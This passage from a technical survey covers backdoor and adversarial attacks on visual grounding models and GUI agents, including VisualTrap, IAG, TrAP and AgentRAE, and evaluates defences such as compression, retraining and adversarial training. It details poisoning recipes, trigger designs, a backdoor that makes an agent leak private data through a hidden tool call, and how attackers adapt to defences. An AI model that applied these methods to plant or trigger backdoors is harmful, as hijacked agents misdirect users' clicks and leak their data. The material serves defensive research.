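where $\oplus$ means putting the trigger into the image and $y^*$ is the attacker's output. This suits models that write sentences. TrojVLM, which *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, makes a model insert a predetermined text into its captions and answers. The backdoors in *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026) either add a fixed string to the correct answer or replace the answer with a refusal. Outputs like these make sense for any photograph.

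A backdoor that makes a grounding model return a fixed location will rarely select a meaningful target. The coordinates of a "Pay now" button on one page may be blank space on the next, and a fixed box in a photograph will often contain nothing of interest. Backdoor attacks on segmentation models have the same problem. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) plants backdoors in Segment Anything that distort a mask, erase it or create one where there is no object. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025), one trigger makes the model return a circle in the middle of the frame, regardless of what is there.

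The results for the circle also show that a user's prompt can weaken a backdoor's effect. With the trigger at random places and a poison rate of 5%, the attack on SAM 2 succeeded 95.4% of the time when the user's prompt was a point, 88.5% when it was a box and 47.6% when it was a full mask. The more precisely the prompt located the object, the harder it was to override. A phrase contains no coordinates, so text prompts may be among the easier ones to override.

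An attacker who wants to choose a different target in each image could train a separate trigger for every target. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) points out that this changes the model more as the number of targets grows, until both the attack and the model's accuracy on clean images suffer. *Imperio* (Chow, Wei and Yu, 2024) measured the effect on image classifiers with One-to-N, an attack that uses a patch of a different colour for each class. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with 10 classes of clothing, but only 3.4% of the time with 200 classes of everyday objects, where accuracy on clean images also fell from 55.7% to 14.9%.

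Marksman and Imperio replace the list of triggers with a network that generates them. Marksman's generator receives the target class and the image, and Imperio's receives a plain-language instruction. Both reached almost 100% attack success on the 200 classes and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points. A classifier's targets are all known during training, but in grounding the attacker may choose new ones afterward, such as "the kid in white" or "the unsubscribe link", and the model also has to find them in the image.

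### VisualTrap, a patch that marks the place

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisualTrap*, avoid the problem by making the trigger its own target. If the patch $\delta$ is at position $p$, the backdoored model returns $p$:

$$f(x\oplus\delta_p,\;q)=p .$$

To poison an example, the attacker places a patch of random noise, 20 by 20 pixels by default, at a random spot on a screenshot. The attacker then replaces the correct coordinates with those of the patch and leaves the element's description unchanged. Because the same patch appears with many different descriptions, the model learns to ignore the description when the patch is present.

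The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2-VL on a tenth of SeeClick's training data. They poisoned 6,551 of the 65,487 grounding examples, or 10%. On ScreenSpot, the smaller model then returned the patch's location for 94.1% of screenshots that contained the patch, and the larger one for 94.8%. Models trained on unpoisoned data returned the same locations 2 to 3% of the time. Accuracy on clean screenshots barely changed, from 71.0% to 71.6% for the smaller model and from 79.0% to 78.7% for the larger.

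Ye and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor survives when someone else builds an agent from the model. For phone tasks (AITW) and web tasks (Mind2Web), they fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean data. For a third benchmark, OmniACT, they used the poisoned model without fine-tuning and had GPT-4o plan the actions. These are the attack success rates for the smaller model, including versions in which only one part of the model learned from the poisoned data:

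| Part trained on poisoned data | ScreenSpot | Phone tasks | Web tasks | OmniACT, web | OmniACT, desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 0–3.1% | 4.3–6.1% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Whole model | 94.1% | 72.5–75.0% | 90.9–94.0% | 82.2% | 39.0% |
| Vision encoder | 93.8% | 74.3–75.4% | 84.2–91.5% | 85.5% | 38.5% |
| Language model | 77.2% | 8.8–16.8% | 14.3–53.0% | 37.6% | 20.3% |

Poisoning the vision encoder alone works about as well as poisoning the whole model. Poisoning the language model alone works less well, and most of the effect disappears after clean fine-tuning. A likely reason is that the patch is a small, meaningless texture, which the vision encoder can learn to represent strongly if it is trained on poisoned data. When only the language model is poisoned, it has to rely on whatever trace of the patch the unchanged encoder passes on. This would also explain why making the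 noise fainter mattered little when the vision encoder was poisoned but mattered more when only the language model was. The gap between the two methods was narrower in the larger model, where a backdoor in the language model alone still succeeded 50 to 83% of the time after fine-tuning.

The backdoor might not survive full fine-tuning, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's original weights but leaves those weights unchanged, so the poisoned weights stayed in place.

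The low success rate on OmniACT's desktop tasks probably comes from the size of the screenshots. These have a much higher resolution, and the model shrinks large images before it processes them. If a screenshot is shrunk to half its width, a 20-pixel patch becomes a 10-pixel patch with its noise blurred together. An attacker who knew the victim's screen size could try a larger patch. Desktop software doesn't itself prevent the attack, which succeeded on about 97% of ScreenSpot's desktop images even though the training data contained no desktop images. GPT-4o's descriptions can't be the main cause, because OmniACT's web tasks used them too.

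### IAG, a pattern that describes the object

VisualTrap can only send a click to a place where the attacker has put the patch. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *IAG*, wanted to direct the model to any object already in the picture, using a faint pattern spread over the whole image. *IAG* appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in 2026. With the photograph of the children, the attack would go as follows:

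1. The attacker writes a description of the target, such as "the kid in white".
2. A part of an unmodified language model turns the description into vectors.
3. A generator network combines these vectors with the photograph and produces a pattern of the same size.
4. A program adds the pattern to the photograph.
5. A user asks for "The kid in red", and the backdoored model returns the box of the child in white.

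The attacker trains the generator and the grounding model together for three purposes. The model must answer correctly on clean images, return the target's box when the pattern is present, and the pattern must be hard to see. If $r$ is the pattern, $y$ the correct answer and $y^*$ the answer with the target's box, the loss, averaged over examples and tokens, is

$$L=-\log p(y\mid x,q)-\log p(y^*\mid x+r,q)+0.5\,\big(L_{\text{pixel}}+0.05\,L_{\text{perceived}}\big).$$

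The last two terms measure how much the pattern changes the pixel values and estimate how different the image will look to a person. Li and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images. In each one, they picked one annotated object as the attacker's target and used the query for another, so the correct answer always differed from the attacker's.

They applied the IoU rule to photographs and the click rule to ShowUI, a set of web screenshots, with the attacker's target in place of the correct object. The success rates were:

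| Test set | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL-2.5-8B | Ferret-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 58.9% | 66.9% | 48.9% |
| RefCOCO+ | 54.7% | 68.1% | 40.7% |
| RefCOCOg | 47.3% | 50.2% | 35.3% |
| Flickr30k Entities | 40.0% | 45.8% | 53.8% |
| ShowUI | 25.7% | 32.3% | 34.7% |

Clean accuracy fell only slightly. InternVL, for example, dropped from 90.3% to 89.5% on RefCOCO. The paper puts the loss at less than 3%, which is true for these tests but not for all the others it reports. Ferret lost 4.2 points on RefCOCO+ testB.

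The pattern changes a typical pixel value by about 6 out of 255, judging by the reported image quality. Training penalizes larger changes but, unlike a fixed perturbation budget, sets no hard limit on them. Making the pattern fainter lowers the attack's success rate. When Li and colleagues doubled the weight of the visibility terms, success on RefCOCO fell from 66.9% to 48.7%, while image quality improved by less than 2 decibels.

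#### Older attacks as a comparison

Li and colleagues also adapted One-to-N, Marksman and Imperio to grounding. Set beside Chow and colleagues' results on classifiers, the success rates on InternVL show how much harder open-ended targets are:

| Attack | Classifier, 200 classes | RefCOCO | ShowUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-N | 3.4% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Marksman | 100% | 16.4% | 6.3% |
| Imperio | 99.8% | 65.5% | 16.0% |
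| IAG | n/a | 66.9% | 32.3% |

Only Imperio came close to IAG. It beat IAG in one of the 15 combinations of model and test set, RefCOCOg with InternVL, by 52.4% to 50.2%. In this version, Imperio computes its pattern from the description alone. Its score on RefCOCO suggests that also fitting the pattern to the image adds little for ordinary photographs. Fitting matters more on screenshots, at least for InternVL. For LLaVA, IAG's lead on ShowUI was only 5 points on 300 screenshots, which could be chance.

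Fixed triggers also did better than One-to-N's results suggest. Li and colleagues tested three backdoors, including TrojVLM, with a separate trigger for every target in the training data. For a new target, they used the trigger whose training description was closest in meaning, so a "brown pony" might get the trigger for a "horse". These attacks succeeded 42.5 to 47.8% of the time on RefCOCO. A large enough dictionary of triggers can therefore cover many unfamiliar targets, although Li and colleagues report that this took about ten times as long.

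#### What the ablations show

When Li and colleagues gave InternVL the pattern alone, without the photograph underneath, the attack still succeeded 63.0% of the time on RefCOCO. They conclude that the pattern contains information about the meaning of the target. It must also contain spatial information, because a description without a picture isn't enough to locate an object. The generator has access to the photograph, so its pattern probably preserves the outlines of the scene or even marks the target's position. The attacker's generator may therefore do part of the work of locating the object before the victim's model receives the image.

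Training the generator and the model one after the other, instead of together, lowered success from 66.9% to 50.1% on RefCOCO and from 50.2% to 24.2% on RefCOCOg. Removing the loss on the model's answers reduced success to zero, because nothing then taught the model to respond to the pattern. The poison rate mattered much less, with success only about 5% lower at a 1% rate than at a 5% rate.

In a further test, the descriptions were of objects that weren't in the image, and the model's accuracy on the user's actual query fell by more than 50 percentage points on every dataset. An attacker who gets the description wrong may still make the model miss the object the user asked for.

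#### Attacks that change only the input

Li and colleagues compared IAG with three attacks on unmodified models to show that planting a backdoor is worth the effort. The first attack trained only the pattern generator, the second printed "Here is the grounding target" on the target, and the third used projected gradient descent. On RefCOCO with InternVL, these attacks succeeded 4.2%, 3.8% and 5.4% of the time, while IAG succeeded 66.9% of the time. On ShowUI, none of the three exceeded 8.3%.

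The comparison makes attacks on the input look weaker than they are. The gradient attack had a budget of 8/255 and took 50 steps of 0.16/255 each, so a pixel could change by the full budget only if every step went in the same direction. With half that budget, MissClick steered clicks to a chosen element about as often as IAG did on ShowUI. The models and screenshots differ, so these results don't establish which approach is better, but MissClick shows that an attacker can control a click without a backdoor.

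The backdoor has a practical advantage over MissClick, which has to start over for each screenshot and instruction. IAG's generator produces a pattern in a single pass, and the same pattern is meant to work for whatever the user asks.

### Why marking a place succeeds more often

VisualTrap succeeded about 94% of the time on screenshots and IAG at most 35%. The test sets and models differ, but the gap is too large for those differences alone to explain.

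VisualTrap's model has to learn only one new skill, finding a patch of noise that looks the same in every image. It can ignore the instruction and the rest of the screen. This can be much easier than its real task. After fine-tuning on Mind2Web, the smaller agent clicked the patch more than 90% of the time but got only 19 to 24% of the steps right on clean pages.

IAG's model has to do two harder things: recover a description from a faint pattern, often a description that never occurred in training, and then locate the object. Any weakness in ordinary grounding limits the second step. On RefCOCO, InternVL's success rate under attack was about three quarters of its accuracy on clean images. On ShowUI, the proportion was 42 to 45% for all three models. Ordinary grounding errors therefore explain only part of the failures. The rest probably come from confusing one target with another, because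 a web page can have hundreds of links and buttons, many with similar names.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They used the same kind of generator to make LLaVA answer questions about photographs with one of 1,000 hateful sentences, all of which had occurred in training. The attack succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with 58.9% for boxes on RefCOCO. The model can evidently distinguish a thousand patterns when it has been trained on every possible output and doesn't have to locate anything in the image.

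### Backdoors in text-guided detectors

Text-guided detectors are open to a different attack because users often adapt them to a narrow task with a few hundred of their own images. One way to do this with little compute is prompt tuning, which trains a small set of extra vectors fed in alongside the image and text and leaves the detector's weights unchanged. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2026) consider a user who pays a contractor to tune Grounding DINO. The contractor trains about 200,000 parameters and plants a backdoor in them.

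Their attack, TrAP, optimises the extra vectors and a visible patch together. Small patches are hard to learn from, so training starts with a patch 20% of the object's width and height and ends with one at 10%. For an object in a 200-by-200-pixel box, the final patch would measure 20 by 20 pixels.

One version of the attack keeps the box and changes the label. With "bus" as the target class, the model labels a motorcycle with the patch on it as a bus, so a user who searches for a bus receives a box around a motorcycle. On six specialised datasets, this succeeded for 75 to 100% of the objects with Grounding DINO and 84 to 100% with GLIP. Average precision on clean images also rose above that of the untuned detector in every case, so the customer would see the improvement they had paid for.

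The other version makes objects disappear, and its success rates are misleading. A variant that tuned only the text side scored 100% on every dataset. On the vehicle images, however, its average precision was 78.6 both with and without the patch, so the patch had no effect. The success rate counts objects that get no confident box when the patch is present, so a detector that is rarely confident about the target class scores high even if the patch does nothing. Raj and Arora therefore also require a large drop in average precision.

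By that standard, TrAP worked on five of the six datasets. Average precision fell from 83.5 to 6.8 on vehicles, but it fell only from 39.8 to 35.2 on aerial drone images. The results also weaken the case for tuning both image and text. Tuning both clearly helped to change labels, but when the goal was to make objects disappear, tuning the image side alone gave a lower average precision under attack on four of the six datasets.

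TrAP depends on the wording of the user's prompt, which is a weakness. The attack that made the model label vehicles as "Bus" almost stopped working when the prompt said "A Bus", although Raj and Arora expect training on several wordings to help. VisualTrap avoids this problem by training the model to ignore the wording.

### Backdoors that trigger an action

Some backdoors in computer-using agents target the agent's actions directly instead of its grounding. Cheng and colleagues use a trigger with two conditions, one on the user's request, such as the words "Change the setting", and one on the agent's situation, such as its earlier steps. When both hold, the agent calls a malicious tool in the background, for example to leak private data, and then finishes the user's task. On OS-Atlas, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on average.

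In *AgentRAE*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the app icon in a phone notification as the trigger. A notification from TikTok can make the agent declare its task complete, and one from Discord can make it click a preset point. They first train the model to tell the small icons apart, then to link each icon to an action. In tests with three icons on four agents, the average success rate was between 90.2 and 95.9%. A standard poisoning attack without the first stage reached 36.6 to 82.4%.

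The click in this attack is a fixed output, a type poorly suited to grounding. It can still be useful to an attacker on a phone, where some buttons are always in the same place. But Luo and colleagues count a click as correct if it lands no more than 14% of the screen away from the preset point, so a click counted as correct would often miss a small button.

One robot backdoor has an effect closer to that of a false location. *TMT* (2026) shows a simulated example of an attack called GoBA. The backdoored robot is told to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket, but it picks up and carries a "toxic box" instead. Its movements look purposeful throughout, so an observer who didn't know the instruction would have no reason to stop it.

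### How realistic the access is

Each attack needs access twice, once to plant the backdoor and again to show the model the trigger:

| Attack | Access before deployment | Access when attacking |
|---|---|---|
| VisualTrap | Share of the training data, or published weights | One small patch on the screen |
| IAG | Fine-tuning and publishing the model | The whole image |
| TrAP | Tuning the detector for the user | A patch on the object |
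| *Hidden Ghost Hand* | Control of training | None, once the conditions occur |
| *AgentRAE* | Fine-tuning and publishing the model, or a compromised provider | A message to the user's phone |
| *Robot Collapse* | An extra module in the robot's software | A trigger object in view |

Poisoning a dataset requires the least access to the model, but the attacker has to poison a large share of the data. With 5% of the grounding data poisoned, VisualTrap still succeeded nearly 90% of the time when it targeted the vision encoder. SeeClick's full dataset is about ten times as large as the sample in these experiments, so if success depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, an attacker would have to plant about 33,000 false examples. A random sample of 100 examples would then contain at least one false one more than 99% of the time. A reviewer would see an instruction paired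 with the wrong place on the screen, but might take it for an ordinary labelling mistake.

An attacker who only supplies data also can't choose which part of the model learns from it. Ye and colleagues made that choice by freezing the other part. If a developer froze the vision encoder during grounding training, the attacker would get only the weaker version of the backdoor.

Publishing a poisoned model removes these limits, because the attacker controls the whole training process. It also needs little hardware, since Luo and colleagues ran both of their training stages on a single 80 GB GPU. The difficulty is getting anyone to use the model. As evidence of the danger, Cheng and colleagues cite download counts from September 2025, about 3,300 for OS-Atlas and 106,000 for UI-TARS. Those downloads came from the original developers' pages, so they show that people use open models for agents,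 but not that they would choose a stranger's copy. The attacker would have to offer a model that looked better than the original, or break into the developer's account.

Of these attacks, IAG requires the most from an attacker at the moment of attack. Its generator has to process the finished image and change all of it, but a seller or advertiser controls only part of a page and doesn't know the size of the user's window. Li and colleagues tested IAG on photographs and screenshots they had taken themselves, but they added the pattern digitally afterwards. Someone who owns the entire page could alter more of the image, but could also mislead an agent more simply, for example by relabelling a button.

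VisualTrap's patch fits inside a product picture or a profile photo, which makes it the more plausible threat to a computer-using agent. AgentRAE's trigger is even easier to deliver, since anyone who can message the user can send it. Yang and colleagues' decoy icons attracted clicks less often than VisualTrap's patch, but they don't require a poisoned model.

The VisualTrap and IAG papers demonstrate these attacks on models the researchers poisoned themselves. Neither documents a poisoned grounding model in public circulation, so the success rates show how well a backdoor works once it is in place, but not how often one is planted in practice.

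## Defences tried on grounding models

Most of the defence results for grounding come from papers about attacks, which usually test a few existing defences to see whether the attack survives. Few of those defences were designed for models that return a location. The tests cover cleaning the image, repairing the model and training it to resist attacks. Checks on the location just before an agent acts on it are mostly still proposals.

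### Cleaning the image

Adversarial noise often changes sharply from one pixel to the next, and both JPEG compression and blurring remove such detail. JPEG represents each 8-by-8-pixel block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and stores the fine ones less precisely. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours.

Ran and Zhao applied each method to screenshots they had altered with MissClick. They used JPEG at quality 75 and a Gaussian blur over 3 by 3 pixels:

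| Model | Cleaning | Accuracy on clean screenshots | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | None | 84.2% | 75.1% | 44.9% |
| OS-Atlas | JPEG | 79.3% | 19.6% | 4.6% |
| OS-Atlas | Blur | 80.8% | 20.9% | 3.1% |
| UGround | None | 88.3% | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| UGround | JPEG | 87.5% | 16.8% | 3.8% |
| UGround | Blur | 87.7% | 13.1% | 2.3% |

Cleaning probably causes some of the remaining misses. JPEG lowers OS-Atlas's clean accuracy by 5 points, so it spoils at least 6% of the clicks the model would otherwise get right. That could account for almost a third of the 19.6%. On UGround, cleaning lowers accuracy by less than one point and looks worthwhile. But MissClick's search did not account for compression or blur, and Ran and Zhao warn that the results don't show how well cleaning would work against an attack that does.

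Li and colleagues used the same JPEG quality against IAG, the backdoor triggered by a faint pattern over the whole image, and got a very different result. They also tried two filters over 3 by 3 pixels, one taking the mean and the other the median. These are the results for InternVL-2.5:

| Cleaning | RefCOCO, attack success | RefCOCO, clean accuracy | RefCOCOg, attack success | RefCOCOg, clean accuracy |
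|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 89.5% | 50.2% | 84.6% |
| Mean filter | 67.2% | 88.8% | 49.1% | 82.1% |
| Median filter | 66.9% | 89.1% | 48.5% | 82.7% |
| JPEG | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.4% | 82.0% |

On RefCOCO, JPEG compression seems to have made the model worse at locating anything, including the attacker's target. Attack success was 75% of clean accuracy before compression and 78% after it. On RefCOCOg, the same ratio fell from 59% to 50%, so compression did weaken the backdoor there. Clean accuracy fell by 14.5 points on RefCOCO but only 2.6 points on RefCOCOg, which is odd because both datasets consist of COCO photographs.

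Cleaning works on MissClick but hardly at all on IAG, probably because IAG's pattern consists mostly of shapes several pixels wide, which survive averaging. The best clue comes from the filters. The blur used on MissClick and the mean filter used on IAG both shrink random noise that differs at every pixel to roughly a third of its size, yet MissClick collapsed and IAG was unaffected. The strength of IAG's pattern is unlikely to explain this, because IAG typically changes a pixel value by about 6 out of 255, while MissClick may change it by 16.

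The two attacks also produce their patterns differently. MissClick adjusts each pixel for one screenshot and a fixed model, and its search does not favour patterns that still work after a small disturbance. IAG trains the model together with the pattern generator on thousands of images, so the model can learn to respond to many similar patterns. The cleaning tests on IAG used only photographs, and its patterns could be more fragile on screenshots.

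Visible patches require other defences. Raj and Arora tested two against TrAP, the backdoor that makes Grounding DINO label a vehicle with a small patch on it as a bus. One, PatchDrop, blacks out random squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Blacking out half the squares reduced the attack success rate only from 79% to 63%, while average precision on clean images fell from 64.9 to 43.9.

The other method, PAD, looks for a suspicious patch and covers it. Against a version of TrAP with a checkerboard trigger, the attack success rate was 48% without PAD and 50% with it. PAD often covered part of the vehicle and left the trigger visible. The two-point rise could be chance, but PAD clearly didn't help.

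Simple cleaning is unlikely to do much against VisualTrap either. Ye and colleagues propose searching screenshots for patches of noise but did not test this. Their attack still worked well when they rescaled the images by factors between 0.5 and 2. They also point out that an attacker could use a trigger that looks like an ordinary icon, which a filter could hardly remove without removing real icons too.

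### Repairing the model

Someone who suspects a backdoor in a downloaded model can train it further on clean data. Ye and colleagues tested this defence against VisualTrap. Clean data amounting to 30% of the original training set cut the attack success rate from about 80% to 40% when they had poisoned only the language model, but even 50% had little effect when they had poisoned the vision encoder.

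Clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly teach the model to change its response to it. The response can still fade if it depends on weights that the new training alters. This may be what happens in the language model, which receives only a weak trace of the patch. But the encouraging result applies only when the language model is poisoned, and an attacker who publishes a model has the least reason to do that because they can poison the vision encoder instead.

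Li and colleagues report that retraining IAG's backdoored model on clean data lowered attack success on RefCOCO from 66.9% to 63.6%. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers left it at 66.2%, which is unsurprising because such rounding is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. PAR, a method for removing backdoors from CLIP by disturbing the image features during training, left it at 66.1%.

Li and colleagues also tried two methods that look for traces of poisoning. The first, Spectral Signature, searches for training examples whose internal features stand out. If $h_i$ is the feature vector of example $i$, $\bar h$ the average and $v$ the direction in which the features vary most, the usual score is

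$$\tau_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

With Spectral Signature, the defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between features within a class. On RefCOCO+, attack success fell from 68.1% to 67.5% with Spectral Signature and 67.2% with Beatrix. On RefCOCOg, it rose from 50.2% to 50.8% with Spectral Signature and 54.2% with Beatrix.

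Both methods come from classification, where the defender can compare examples that share a label, and poisoned examples often share a trigger. Grounding data has no class labels, and IAG makes a new trigger for every image and target. Spectral Signature also needs the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have.

TrAP has a simpler remedy. It leaves the detector's own weights unchanged, so the customer can discard the extra vectors that the contractor trained. On the vehicle images, this would lower average precision from 64.9 to 61.5, a tolerable loss. On the aerial drone images, average precision would fall from 46.0 to 15.1, and the customer would lose most of the performance they had paid for.

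### Training a model to resist

Tian and colleagues made grounding one of the main tests of their defence, Function-word De-Attention. The defence is based on the idea that function words such as "the" and "of" are a weak point. These words carry little meaning but occur constantly, so an attacker may find it easier to pull an image's features towards them than towards a word such as "motorcycle".

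The defence changes how ALBEF combines a phrase with an image:

1. The text encoder processes the phrase twice, once normally and once with everything except the function words masked.
2. An attention head computes its ordinary output $A$ from the full phrase.
3. The same head computes how strongly the function words alone match each part of the image. It turns these scores into two further outputs, $A_{\text{img}}$, with weights that add up to 1 over the image, and $A_{\text{word}}$, with weights that add up to 1 over the words.
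4. The head subtracts each of these from $A$ and keeps the smaller result:

$$\hat A=\min\big(A-G(A_{\text{img}}),\;A-G(A_{\text{word}})\big).$$

The gate $G$ controls how much to subtract. Tian and colleagues apply this to half of the heads in the first two layers that combine text and image, then fine-tune the model as usual.

They compared it with TeCoA and FARE, two methods of adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that an attack has altered. The aim is to find weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even for the worst permitted change to each image:

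$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon} L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,q,\,y)\Big].$$

The table shows results for targeted attacks on RefCOCO+. The success rates are averages over three attacks and both test sets:

| Defence | Clean accuracy, testA | Clean accuracy, testB | Success at 2/255 | Success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 46.3% | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| TeCoA | 64.7% | 45.0% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
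| FARE | 64.2% | 44.7% | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Function-word De-Attention | 66.8% | 46.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Tian and colleagues describe this as a drop of more than 90%, which is the average of the relative drops in the separate tests. The absolute drop is 7 to 8 percentage points, because the attacks seldom worked on the undefended model. The defence kept clean accuracy almost unchanged, but these tests can't show how well it would work against an attack that succeeds half the time.

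Untargeted attacks succeeded more often, between 20% and 32% of the time without a defence. TeCoA cut the average success rate from 22.4% to 11.7% at a budget of 2/255, and from 26.4% to 14.1% at 4/255. Adding Function-word De-Attention left the average at 11.7% at 2/255 and lowered it to 13.6% at 4/255, so most of the reduction came from adversarial training. Even these attacks may have been weak. At 2/255, an automated version of projected gradient descent that researchers generally consider stronger succeeded less often on the undefended model than the plain version did, at 20.1% compared with 27.5%.

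The function-word explanation is also less certain than the results suggest. In image-text retrieval, subtracting the attention of function words reduced attack success by 23% in relative terms, but subtracting that of adjectives still reduced it by 15%. Much of the benefit may come from subtracting some attention, whichever words it belongs to.

RefCOCO+ suits this defence because its phrases contain no location words. Prepositions such as "behind" and "under" are also function words, and they can determine which object a phrase refers to, as in "the cup behind the box". A test on RefCOCO or RefCOCOg would show whether the defence makes models worse at grounding such phrases. Tian and colleagues expect the defence to carry over easily to models like LLaVA or Qwen, but they have not applied it to them. These models lack the separate layers for combining text and image that the defence modifies,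 and most current grounding models are of this type.

#### Robust vision encoders

Researchers have tested adversarial training for grounding, using TeCoA and FARE, but only in a mild form. Tian and colleagues trained the TeCoA and FARE models with a perturbation budget of 1/255 to keep their clean accuracy close to that of the new defence.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, went much further by replacing LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder with one trained on adversarial images throughout its pre-training on web images and captions. They then trained the rest of the model as usual. Under their strongest attack, with a budget of 8/255, the model answered 25.9% of questions about images correctly, compared with 14.2% with a FARE encoder and none with the original encoder. Accuracy on clean images fell only from about 54.5% to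 51.9%.

When the encoder was already robust, training the projection layer and language model on adversarial images as well raised accuracy under attack to 30.2%. The same training with the ordinary CLIP encoder left accuracy under attack at zero and lowered accuracy on clean images to 36.5%. Adversarial training apparently works only if the encoder is robust to begin with.

These scores are for question answering, and Malik and colleagues found similar gains in captioning. Neither task measures whether an attacker can move the box a model predicts. An encoder that ignores small changes to the pixels should make most attacks on grounding harder, but it might also discard detail that a model needs to find a small icon. The closest evidence on that loss of detail comes from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. Accuracy on unattacked images was 42.9% with CLIP, 39.0% with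 the new encoder and 31.0% with FARE. The new encoder's loss of about 4 points could matter on screens full of small text, and FARE's loss of about 12 almost certainly would.

The training objective may also need to change. Malik and colleagues make their training images by raising the loss on the whole answer. Against OS-Atlas, attacks using that kind of loss caused only about half as many misses as attacks using Ran and Zhao's click-based objective. A grounding model trained only against the weaker attack could remain vulnerable to the stronger one.

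### Checking the location before acting

An agent could locate the requested element several times, for example on a compressed copy, on a crop or with a rephrased instruction, and click only if the answers agree. MissClick's results allow a rough estimate for the compressed copy. The attack would have to steer the model to the attacker's target on both versions of the screenshot, so it couldn't succeed more often than it does on the compressed version alone. Targeted success on OS-Atlas would therefore be at most 4.6%, down from 44.9%.

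This defence causes false alarms. On clean screenshots, compression turns a correct click into a wrong one in at least 5% of tasks, so the agent would stop needlessly about once in every 20 clicks. If these errors are independent, about 40% of ten-click tasks would have at least one false alarm.

This check would probably fail against backdoors, because all the answers could point to the same wrong place. A model backdoored by VisualTrap returns the patch's location regardless of the instruction, and IAG's pattern survives filtering. Crops could expose VisualTrap, but only if one excluded the patch and kept the real target.

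Rephrasing has a measured result for TrAP, and it is mixed. Raj and Arora replaced "Bus" in the prompt with three alternatives:

| Prompt | Attack success | Average precision, clean images | Average precision, images with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 79% | 64.9 | 15.1 |
| Buses | 71% | 64.0 | 24.3 |
| Omnibus | 49% | 63.5 | 30.3 |
| A Bus | 4% | 62.9 | 29.4 |

The wording "A Bus" almost eliminated false detections of buses, the attacker's chosen label. But the detector still made many other mistakes on images with patches, and its average precision on them was less than half its normal level. Rewording can even help an attacker, as it did with MiniCPM-V in Liang and colleagues' tests.

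Asking the user to confirm a payment or deletion helps only if the program checks the element at the predicted coordinates. If the plan is to press "Cancel" but the click will land on "Pay now", a program that checks only the plan will not ask for confirmation. Ye and colleagues propose a broader check that monitors an agent for suspicious clicks. They warn that a trigger's effects may unfold over several steps, which would make timely detection resource-intensive, and they give no detection rates.

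MissClick's digit objective would not work as it stands on a model that outputs no coordinates, such as GUI-Actor. But an attacker with the weights could optimise the predicted location directly, perhaps more easily, since there would be no digits to choose. The attack on image embeddings doesn't use the output. WebMirage showed that agents that choose from a numbered list aren't safe either.

### What an adaptive test requires

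An adaptive attacker includes the defence in the search, much as designers of printed patches include changes in angle and lighting. If the defence is a fixed blur, the attacker only has to blur the image before every pass through the model. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker substitutes a smooth approximation during the search. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the loss over many samples.

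The extra computation is modest: averaging over 20 samples for 100 steps takes 2,000 passes per screenshot instead of 100. MissClick could also use fewer steps, since it matched or beat the 100-step results of earlier attacks within 10 to 30 steps.

Malik and colleagues ran a test of this type on a defence that adds random noise to images just before an ordinary LLaVA model processes them. Their attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies. The noise still raised accuracy in captioning and question answering from near zero to about the level of the robust models. They caution that the result doesn't extend to an attacker with complete knowledge of the defence. For grounding, a test would also have to measure how far the noise itself moves the click.

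Function-word De-Attention has been tested against one adaptive attack, in which Tian and colleagues hid the function words while computing the altered image. On grounding, the attack succeeded about 2% of the time or less. In retrieval with the model TCL, at a budget of 4/255, it succeeded more often with the defence than without it (86.2% against 81.6% when searching for images by text). A more demanding grounding test would target ALBEF's ranking of boxes, and would first need to show that the attack works well on the undefended model.

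A backdoor attacker can adapt to defences during training, for example by training IAG's generator on compressed images or TrAP on several wordings of the prompt. Li and colleagues describe some of their tests as "adaptive defense", meaning steps a user might take, such as compression or retraining. Their attacker did not train against any of these steps, so a version of IAG trained to withstand JPEG compression might lose even less than the 8.6 points it lost on RefCOCO.

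## Why attack and defence research came late

Defences for grounding have had little testing, partly because there were few attacks to test them against. ReferItGame brought referring expressions to ordinary photographs in 2014, and by 2017 researchers were attacking captioning models. Grounding did not become the main target of an attack paper until 2024.

### How large the gap is

Counting papers by keyword is misleading. A search for "adversarial" and "grounding" would find *FORUM* (2026), which involves no attacker. Its "adversarial" test set, Ref-Adv, consists of difficult but unaltered photographs. The search would also find *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which disrupts the links between image regions and words but measures the effect on tasks such as question answering and captioning. A search of titles would miss VLATTACK and OT-Attack, although both report grounding results.

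*Awesome-LVLM-Attack*, a running list of attacks on vision-language models, has 27 papers under adversarial attacks in Ecosyste.ms' copy from late 2024. The word "grounding" appears in only one of their titles, that of a paper by Gao and colleagues. But the titles don't show every task the papers test. At least three of the 27 papers report grounding results, and none of the titles mentions captioning or question answering, which are far more common test tasks.

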